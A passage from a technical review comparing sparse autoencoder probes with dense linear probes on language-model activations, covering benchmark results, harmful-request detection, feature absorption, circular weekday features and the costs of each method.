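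The rule prevents a researcher from training many sparse probes and reporting the one with the best test score. Suppose six sparse probes and the best baseline are equally good, and chance shifts each test AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the six scores will be about 0.025 too high on average, which would look like an advantage for sparse autoencoders. Chance inflates the highest validation score in the same way, but it doesn't inflate the test score of the probe selected by that score, so the expected gain under the rule is zero. A sparse probe also can't win by beating a weak baseline, because it is compared with the best of five tuned baselines.

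Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be slightly unfair to sparse probes, because adding several of them makes it more likely that a poor one will score well on validation data by luck and displace a better baseline. But sparse probes also did worse on average in a direct comparison of test scores.

### Results in the four conditions

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule selected a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was expected, since a dense probe should do well in these conditions.

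In the harder conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. The rule selected sparse probes on up to 40 datasets, but this did not meaningfully raise the average test score at any sample size or share. With very few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of sparse probes, so the number of selections there does not show that sparse probes were better.

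The experiment on wrong labels flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupts the validation labels, so the experiment dropped the rule, which depends on them, and compared logistic regression on the raw activations with a single sparse probe on 128 latents. The sparse probe did worse on average but better on many individual datasets.

The last condition changed the test texts in eight datasets, for example by translating them or altering the names in them. Logistic regression on raw activations usually held up better than probes on SAE features. One dataset asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A latent labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The latent responded mainly to the English phrase rather than the concept its label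 suggested, so a probe that depends on it alone would also do poorly on the translations.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing latents that looked irrelevant. A language model ranked eight latents by how well their descriptions fitted the task. Dropping the lower-ranked ones raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets but didn't help on a third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of those losses.

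### Evidence spread over many tokens

These results seemed to contradict an earlier finding from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests about biology. They used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a text. The latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on machine-written requests, but slightly worse on human-written ones. The latents' clearest gain was on translated or encoded requests, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations.

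Bricken and colleagues presented this as preliminary work and called raw activations a strong baseline. They had also trained the autoencoder on extra biology text, which an off-the-shelf autoencoder would not have had. For the 0.96 result, the training mix was 90% biology.

The baseline max-pooled each coordinate of the raw activations, which works badly. The highest value of a baseball latent shows whether baseball comes up anywhere in the text, but the highest value of a raw coordinate doesn't show whether any particular concept comes up, because many concepts contribute to it. Suppose the baseball direction is (1, −1) and a text has two tokens, with activations (2, −2) and (2, 2). The first token scores 4 along that direction, but max-pooling the two gives (2, 2), which scores 0.

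Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of their datasets and recorded how often a sparse probe came out best.

| Sparse probes | Baselines | Datasets won by sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooling | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooling | Last token or attention pooling | 8.7% |

Max-pooling increased the sparse probes' share of wins almost ninefold. More than half of that gain disappeared when the researchers added an attention-pooled probe on raw activations and used validation data to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of both kinds of probe. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes the sample as 60 datasets, so the final drop amounts to about five datasets.

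In a post about the project, its two lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, write that promising results for sparse autoencoders disappeared whenever they looked hard for a better baseline, even though they had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled sparse autoencoder probes generally beat last-token probes on raw activations, except on sentiment when examples were few. But they generalized less well in two of four tests on a new language or text format. Tillman and Mossing didn't try attention pooling for the baseline, so their comparison corresponds to the one in which Kantamneni and colleagues' sparse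 autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of datasets.

Another way to improve a probe on raw activations is to add a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and train the probe on the last token of this longer prompt. This requires extra computation for every text. In the experiments, it outperformed the other methods when training examples were few and did about as well as the sparse probes when they were plentiful. This may be because the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, so the probe doesn't have to.

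*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise attributes part of the disagreement over sparse probes to the choice of baseline. It notes that Gallifant and others, who reported a prominent positive result, also used last-token baselines. But the studies differ in their models, data and ways of choosing latents too, so pooling may not explain all of the disagreement.

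### Detecting harmful intent

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task in more depth. Their probes had to detect harmful user requests, whether or not the model refused them. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The data comprised 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from other sources and included kinds of adversarial prompt absent from training.

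The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They lost more accuracy than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution data, though the researchers had predicted they would lose less.

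The gap between probes on autoencoder features and probes on raw activations seemed at first to come from the autoencoders' training data, which had not included the model's own replies in conversations. Further training on such conversations closed about half the gap, and retraining from scratch on conversations worked about equally well. The remaining gap is therefore unlikely to come only from a lack of chat data.

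Two features of the design complicate the comparison. First, the researchers used latents to clean the data before training any probe. One of the best latents responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without the cleaning, the dense probe might have learned this shortcut and done worse out of distribution, so its score of 0.999 may be partly due to the sparse autoencoder. Smith and colleagues think simpler methods might also have found this flaw in the data. Second, the score is so close to perfect that a sparse probe could have matched the dense one on this task but not noticeably beaten it.

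Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. Or it may be one, but the autoencoder missed some of those concepts or learned imprecise versions of them. Latents may also represent misleading correlations as cleanly as the intended concept, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents doesn't protect against shortcuts.

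The team announced that it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for a while. It planned instead to compare models and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason in text before they answer. Smith and colleagues say that the probing results alone would not have justified the change. They also cite the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, the AxBench results, a failed attempt to remove knowledge from models, and the small number of convincing successes. They still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for some purposes, such as investigating puzzling behaviour.

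### Would perfect latents have helped?

The announcement led to a public exchange about what sparse probing tests. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both negative studies, wrote that a complete and clean set of concepts should have worked better. Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed that sparse probing tests whether latents are good. Marks wrote that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if a sparse autoencoder split activations into understandable concepts with nothing missing. In this view, the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the failure counts against a use of interpretability in general rather than against sparse autoencoders in particular.

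Nanda replied that sparse probes would have been good enough if they had performed almost as well as probes on raw activations. But a large gap suggests that the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the autoencoder is bad. Either would make the autoencoder less useful, since people want to detect harmful intent.

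The two positions are partly compatible. Nanda's argument requires only that latents come close to a dense probe, so the ceiling at 0.999 doesn't weaken it. The argument's strength depends on the size of the gap, which was large for single latents but small for five or more. But even a small gap can matter in practice. At an AUROC of 0.99, 1% of positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order, ten times as many as at 0.999.

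Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by having a language model choose irrelevant latents to remove, which helped only a little.

Another commenter suggested that a latent might capture the model's own concept of harm perfectly and still score worse than a probe. If the model's concept differs slightly from the one used to label the data, a probe trained on the labels will fit them better than the latent does. Researchers cannot rule this out for real language models, because nobody knows the models' true concepts.

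### Tests with known concepts

Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from concepts they choose. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from 16,384 known directions, including related and overlapping ones. Logistic regression on the raw activations detected the 4,096 most common concepts with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. The labels here are the true concepts, so a mismatch between labels and concepts can't explain the gap. But the probes learned from more than a million labelled activations, so the result doesn't apply when labels are scarce.

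*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested Marks's claim more directly, although that was not its stated aim. The researchers generated activations in which only a few concepts are present at a time, and trained classifiers to detect one of the concepts. Certain combinations of concepts never occurred in training but were common in the test data. For instance, if baseball always appeared with news reports in training, the test data would pair it with poems.

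Instead of a trained encoder, their method solves a separate problem for each activation $y$. Given a matrix $W$ whose columns are concept directions, it looks for the sparse list of strengths $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

With the true directions in $W$, a classifier trained on these strengths was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. With directions learned from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With many more concepts, the learned directions became poor and the advantage disappeared. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage at any size. Replacing an autoencoder's encoder with the slower calculation hardly helped, so the main problem was the directions the autoencoder had learned.

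In this artificial setting, perfect latents generalised better than a dense probe, which supports Nanda. But the concept to detect was by construction one of the true latents. Marks's doubt is strongest for concepts such as harmful intent, which may not correspond to a true latent. The classifiers could also use every latent, whereas the dispute was about classifiers limited to a few.

### Newer designs and later replications

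Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their method on real activations, using eight text-classification datasets. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Raw activations | Sparse autoencoder | Learned directions, solved for each activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

The sparse autoencoder scores the same as the raw activations on one model and lower on the other. The slower method scores slightly higher on both, which partly reverses the negative results. However, the lead is only 0.17 points, and the test data were of the same kind as the training data, so the large advantage on new combinations has yet to appear in a language model.

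Changes in sparse autoencoder design have made little difference so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. The newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The 113-dataset test may be too coarse to detect small improvements from a new autoencoder design, but this doesn't explain why sparse probes trail dense ones. The datasets are now part of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, which Chanin (2026) audited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. The 113-dataset test was the most reliable measure of quality in the audit. Repeating it on the same autoencoder, with probes on five latents, changed the accuracy of 0.800 by only about 0.002. It separated very different designs well but could hardly distinguish variants of one design. On artificial data, a similar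 probing test gave nearly every autoencoder an accuracy above 0.99, although some had recovered the true directions much better than others.

Single latents compare just as unfavourably with raw activations. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses 600 labelled texts to choose the best single latent and the best single coordinate of the raw activation in a basis from singular value decomposition. The raw coordinate had the higher AUROC in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.1838. These settings cover only nine combinations of model and task, so the 18 results are not independent.

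The pattern extends to a model of protein structure. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a probe on raw activations detected two common protein shapes better than the best single latent did, with F1 scores of 0.85 against 0.73 for helices and 0.82 against 0.51 for strands. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1 in the main part of the model, but only about 82% in the part that generates the structure. The latents therefore held most of the information, but it was spread over many of them.

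When positive examples are scarce, adding negatives is a simple alternative to using a sparse autoencoder. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used 1 to 10 positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. Training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), instead of only as many negatives as positives, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was close to zero.

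Doubling the positives with spam messages that a language model wrote from the few real ones helped about as much as doubling the real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many generated messages, sparse probes kept improving, but probes based on class averages got much worse, perhaps because the new messages were too alike and shifted the average.

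## Why one labelled direction is often enough, and when it is not

Probes on sparse autoencoder latents usually trail probes on raw activations, but the comparisons so far don't show why. The labels may favour the method that uses them most fully. A sparse autoencoder may also lose information, divide concepts differently from the way people do, or spread one concept over more latents than a sparse probe can use.

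### What the labels contribute

A labelled direction is fitted to the same labels that define the concept being tested. Suppose a latent responds equally to all texts about bat-and-ball sports and to nothing else, and a fifth of the negative texts in a baseball test are about cricket. The latent ranks baseball texts above the other four fifths of the negatives but ties them with the cricket texts, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2/2, or 0.9. A direction fitted to labelled texts can separate baseball from cricket.

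On AxBench, latents chosen because their descriptions matched the concept detected it poorly, mostly for lack of labels, since choosing latents with labels closed most of the gap. The lack of labels explains much less about sparse probes, which use the same labels as dense probes to choose and weight their latents.

A probe can also learn errors in its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. Logistic regression on raw activations, a probe on 128 latents and a single latent for ungrammatical text all matched the majority verdict about equally often. But on the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst, presumably because it had learned some of the errors. Since the overall accuracies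 were similar, the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

### Information lost in the reconstruction

A linear probe trained on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions can test for lost information. If latent $i$ has value $z_i$ and writing direction $d_i$, the probe's score is

$$w\cdot\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

This probe can use every latent, so if it does worse than a probe on the raw activations, a limit on the number of latents isn't the cause. Smith and colleagues compared the two for harmful intent. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was with reconstructions than with raw activations.

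| Sparse autoencoder | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The raw probe's AUROC on out-of-distribution data was about 0.999, so a loss of 0.048 raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 0.1% to about 5%. The losses on familiar data are tiny, so the reconstructions keep enough information to separate familiar examples, but they lose some of what the probe needs for unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the 0.048 loss, although it closed about half of the gap for sparse probes. It may have improved individual latents more than it restored missing information.

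A sparse autoencoder's training loss can make it drop a concept that a probe could still read. Suppose a concept contributes strength $s$ along a writing direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others. Giving its latent the value $z$ adds $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$ to the loss. The best value is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept of strength 2 gets a value of 1.5, and one of strength 0.4 gets zero. Penalising the number of active latents, as Gemma Scope does, avoids shrinking the strong concept but still drops the weak one, because including it would reduce the squared error by 0.16 while adding 1 to the penalty.

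A concept may also have no latent. A sparse probe then has to approximate the missing direction from the latents that exist, which is one of Smith and colleagues' explanations for their results. If missing latents were the main problem, larger dictionaries should help. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoders with between about 16,000 and a million latents, the number of latents made little difference to the probes. This doesn't rule out missing latents as the main problem, because larger dictionaries can also divide concepts more finely, which causes other problems. Autoencoders with more latents active at once gave better probes, which is consistent with the idea that sparsity loses information.

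### Latents that split a concept or leave gaps in it

A sparse autoencoder may represent everything needed to detect a concept without having one latent for it. In feature splitting, several narrower latents share the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports that one Gemma Scope autoencoder had a latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with an upper-case "L". Either latent alone misses many words that start with the letter, but a probe on both does much better. Splitting is therefore a minor problem if a few latents cover the whole concept.

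Feature absorption is harder to notice. A latent appears to represent a general concept but stays inactive in some cases that a more specific latent covers. Suppose $p$, the direction for "starts with S", and $c$, the direction for the word "short", are perpendicular unit vectors.

1. Most words that start with S have $p$ in their activation. The activation for "short" contains $p + c$.
2. With one latent for each direction, two latents are active on "short", each with a value of 1. The sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.
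3. If the "short" latent instead has the writing direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, it can rebuild the same activation alone, with a value of $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$.
4. The "starts with S" latent must now be inactive on "short". The reading direction $p - c$ achieves this, since it gives 1 for other words that start with S and 0 for "short".

Absorption gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower penalty, so training favours it. Nothing in a linear probe's training favours absorption. The word "short" scores 1 along $p$, the same as the other words.

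Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers a sparse autoencoder's loss when one concept occurs only together with a more general one. They also demonstrate it on artificial activations containing four concepts with perpendicular directions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made the second concept, present in 5% of activations, occur only with the first, present in 25%. The latent for the first concept stopped responding whenever the second was present, so it missed a fifth of its positive examples. The two concepts that remained independent were unaffected.

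In Gemma-2-2B, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a second latent, for variants of the word "short", was active instead. The second latent's writing direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually is on words that start with S, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing the second latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first took the probe's direction out of this latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect, which shows that the model was using the information the main latent had missed.

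Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, and more often in those with more latents or fewer active at once. No autoencoder's latents matched the linear probes. Spelling is a demanding test because every word is a special case of starting with a particular letter, so absorption may be rarer for other concepts. But baseball also has special cases, such as home runs, that could get their own latents.

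The "living room" latent that failed on French translations may be a case of one concept being split into separate latents by language. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version, but they didn't look for separate latents for the translations. If the concept is split this way, detecting living rooms in any language would take several latents, and English training texts alone wouldn't be enough to identify them.

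### Concepts spread over many latents

The concept in the labels may also be a blend of many of the model's concepts. Harmful intent, for instance, could combine violence, secrecy, dangerous substances and much else. A sparse probe can use only a few of these, while a dense direction can include all of them. If each activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error $e$, the difference in means is

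$$m_+ - m_- = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i + (\bar e_+ - \bar e_-)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the average values of latent $i$ in the two classes, and $\bar e_+$ and $\bar e_-$ are the average errors. This one vector includes every latent that differs between the classes, in proportion to the difference, as well as anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose 50 independent latents each differ between the classes by half a standard deviation. If the values are normally distributed, the sum of $k$ of them has an AUROC of $\Phi(0.5\sqrt{k/2})$. This is 0.64 for one latent, 0.79 for five, 0.94 for 20 and 0.99 for all 50.

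Real probes show the same pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues' sparse probes improved as the number of latents grew, and Smith and colleagues needed about 20 latents to fit their training data. They also note that in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, sparse probes did better on simple datasets with one highly relevant latent than on subtler ones. But splitting and absorption would also make extra latents useful, so these results don't show whether the model blends concepts or the autoencoder divides them badly. The dense probe carried over well to new sources, which would be surprising if harmful intent were only a loose blend that reflected the labellers' judgement. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these causes contribute.

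### Concepts arranged in a circle

One direction can sum any number of concepts, but its score is a single number, and some concepts need more than one number to represent them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into either two statistically independent parts or two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a feature made of both can be reduced to two separate directions. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

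Grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar decoder directions can reveal features that need more than one direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups reconstructed the days of the week and the months as circles, in calendar order.

To test whether models use the circles, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. Before any intervention, Mistral solved only 31 of the 49 weekday problems and Llama only 29, but they solved 125 and 143 of the 144 month problems, respectively.

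Here the autoencoder's latents worked well. Engels and colleagues compared a plane found by grouping latents at layer 8 of Mistral with a plane found using labels. When they intervened at layer 8, the model's token score for the target day exceeded its score for the original answer by 2.01 with the latents' plane and by 2.58 with the labelled one. When they applied the same planes at layer 6, the difference was 2.32 with the latents' plane and about zero with the labelled one.

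One direction can detect a single day of the week even when the days lie on a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced and the circle has radius 1, the direction towards Wednesday gives Wednesday a score of 1, its neighbours 0.62 and the other days less than zero. The difference in means between Wednesday and the other six days points in exactly this direction. But no direction in the plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

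Steering towards "one day later" with a fixed vector also fails, because each day needs a different shift. If every day occurs equally often, the activations before and after the change form the same set, so the difference in means is exactly zero.

The circle of days may not represent continuous time. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does, since adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's activation towards the previous or next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

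The next experiment used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the part of the late-minus-early difference that lies outside the plane of the weekday circle made the predicted hour 1.1 hours later. Moving it in the opposite direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier. One direction therefore worked for time of day, even though the weekdays needed a plane.

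Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states for the weekdays rather than a continuous ring. When they steered around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Seven class averages and the differences between them may therefore be enough to steer from one named day to another. But weekdays are themselves discrete, and the researchers left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

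Their test on web text also shows why matched examples help. Activations for the same weekday were scattered around that day's average by 0.65 times the circle's radius. After they put all seven days into each text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius. Most of the original scatter had come from the surrounding text, which shifts all the days together.

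A clear circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model computes with it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others on cyclic concepts that form a circle in the activations, although the model doesn't use that circle for the computation.

### Combinations and equal averages

Some concepts depend on how two others combine. One direction can easily detect "baseball text in Spanish" if baseball and Spanish each add 1 to the score, since only texts with both reach 2. "The answer is in a different language from the question" is harder. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, the first for the question's language and the second for the answer's, with 1 for Spanish and 0 for English. The mismatches are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the matches are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both classes average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is zero, and no line separates them.

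The same problem arises when two classes have equal averages but different spreads. Suppose one coordinate represents how favourable a film review is, and we want to detect strong opinions.

| Review | Strong opinion? | Coordinate $h$ | Size, $\lvert h\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A masterpiece" | yes | 3 | 3 |
| "Unwatchable" | yes | −3 | 3 |
| "Quite good" | no | 1 | 1 |
| "A bit dull" | no | −1 | 1 |

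Both classes average 0, so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction. Any linear score ranks one strong review above both mild ones and the other below both, so its AUROC is 0.5. The best logistic regression fit gives every review a probability of 1/2. The absolute value of the coordinate separates the classes perfectly.

A sparse probe could succeed here if one latent has the value $\max(0, h)$ and another has $\max(0, -h)$, because their sum is $\lvert h\rvert$. A small neural network, nearest neighbours or decision trees could learn the same rule from the raw activations, and Kantamneni and colleagues included all three among their baselines. The model may also compute the strength of opinion in a later layer and represent it along a new direction, so it is worth trying other layers before a more complicated classifier.

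### Supervised methods that use several directions

Concepts with many possible values need more than one direction. For example, the average activations for six continents can differ along up to five independent directions. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding where a model represents such a variable. One of its tests uses the digit carried when a model adds two numbers.

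1. Run the model on "17+25=", where the ones digits add up to 12 and the model must carry a 1.
2. Run it on "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry.
3. Copy only the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carried digit from the second run into the first.
4. If that part is correct, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

The score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of perpendicular directions to maximise this score. The other trained methods start from existing units, either the raw coordinates of the activation or sparse autoencoder latents, and learn which of them to copy. The last column gives the score for copying the whole activation. Each entry is an average over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

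| Variable and model | DAS | Chosen coordinates | Chosen latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent, Gemma-2-2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's continent, Llama-3.1-8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country, Llama-3.1-8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Position of the correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
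| Carried digit, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest score in every row. The comparison between latents and coordinates is more informative about sparse autoencoders, because both methods use the same supervision to choose their units. The latents do slightly worse on average over layers, and a lack of labels can't explain the difference. When Hoang and colleagues used a similar method for a city's country, it selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 latents, depending on the autoencoder's design.

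The benchmark includes neither difference-in-means nor an ordinary linear probe, so it doesn't show how much worse one labelled direction would perform. AxBench includes both, and on it the fine-tuned edit LoReFT steered better than both difference-in-means and the latents.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the results for the carried digit may be weak either because the models don't use such a variable or because they represent it nonlinearly. A later competition on the same benchmark tested two extensions of DAS that use nonlinear functions in training (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). On Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler extension raised the average score for a city's continent from 75 to 84 and for its country from 58 to 70. It didn't help with the carried digit, where it scored 53 against 54 for DAS.

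The more complex extension adds a small neural network during training, but it did no better on the city variables. Such flexible methods can also learn a variable that the model itself doesn't have, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang found with probes.

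## What each method costs

A difference-in-means direction for a named concept costs about one cent when a language model writes the examples. Training a large sparse autoencoder for one layer costs roughly a thousand dollars in computing time, but that cost can be spread over many concepts. Once the model is running, a linear probe and a single autoencoder latent cost almost the same to use. The comparison changes if experts have to label the examples, or if someone else has already paid for the sparse autoencoder.

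### One direction

Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each example that GPT-4o-mini wrote for AxBench. At that price, 144 examples for one concept would cost less than $0.009, and examples for 16,000 concepts would cost less than about $140. The actual total is closer to half that, because all concepts share one set of negative examples.

Running the model on the examples costs even less. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so running a 9-billion-parameter model to its halfway point takes about 9 billion operations per token. If each of the 144 examples has 200 tokens, the total is 28,800 tokens and about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations. At the prices assumed below, that costs about $0.002, which brings the total to about $0.011 per concept. The researcher only has to store running totals, and the finished direction takes up 14 kilobytes.

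Steering takes more work than detection because someone has to choose the steering strength. On AxBench, this meant generating and judging 70 answers per concept. Steering with a latent requires the same search.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented example of the compute and storage that sparse autoencoders require. The project trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, and variants with different sparsity bring the count to more than 2,000 autoencoders. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

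For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, one training step on 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day, or 195 chip-hours.

Computing the activations takes longer than training the autoencoder on them. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so an autoencoder of this size for Gemma 2 9B, with 940 million weights, needs 5.6 billion operations per token. Running half of the language model to compute the activations needs 9 billion. At the same efficiency, computing them takes another 312 chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2, the total is about $1,010, not counting storage, failed runs or engineers' pay.

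Laboratories can reduce the cost of training autoencoders by storing activations and reusing them. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, but Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. They could therefore train several autoencoders on the same data.

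Each additional layer usually needs its own autoencoder, which is one reason *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls the amount of computation required a major barrier. Larger dictionaries also take more computation to train. The GPT-4 dictionary mentioned earlier has 16 million latents, 122 times as many as in this estimate. Training it on the same number of tokens with ordinary matrix multiplication would take at least 122 times as many operations, assuming GPT-4's activations have at least as many dimensions.

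*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's later collection of autoencoders and related tools, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first collection. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that such collections still require more resources than steering vectors or probes.

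Researchers can train autoencoders for much less time. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used 50 million tokens for its comparison autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. On the assumptions above, using that many tokens would cut the cost of a 131,000-latent autoencoder for the 9B model to about $6, though its latents might be considerably worse.

### Labelling the latents

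People cannot read millions of latents, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline to describe them automatically. Its five methods for scoring the descriptions cost less than earlier scoring methods.

Suppose a language model reads 7,000 tokens to describe and check one latent. At $0.15 per million tokens, that costs about $0.001 per latent, or $140 for all 131,000. Better descriptions cost more. *FADE* (2025), which tests whether descriptions fit their latents, found that more capable models usually wrote better ones. It mostly used only two worked examples in its prompts, to balance quality against cost. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe a latent directly from its writing direction, but the training still requires filtered descriptions, which are expensive to produce.

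Someone may also have paid for the labels in a public dictionary. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia also offers some descriptions from models stronger than GPT-4o-mini.

### When a shared dictionary pays for itself

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of training and labelling a dictionary, $d$ the cost of computing one direction from examples, and $s$ the cost of finding and checking one latent. The dictionary becomes cheaper when the number of concepts $N$ satisfies

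$$N > \frac{F}{d-s}$$

If checking a latent costs as much as computing a direction, the dictionary never recovers its cost. The table uses the estimates above, so $F$ is $1,150 for one layer. In the rows with expert labels, each of the 144 texts costs $1 to label.

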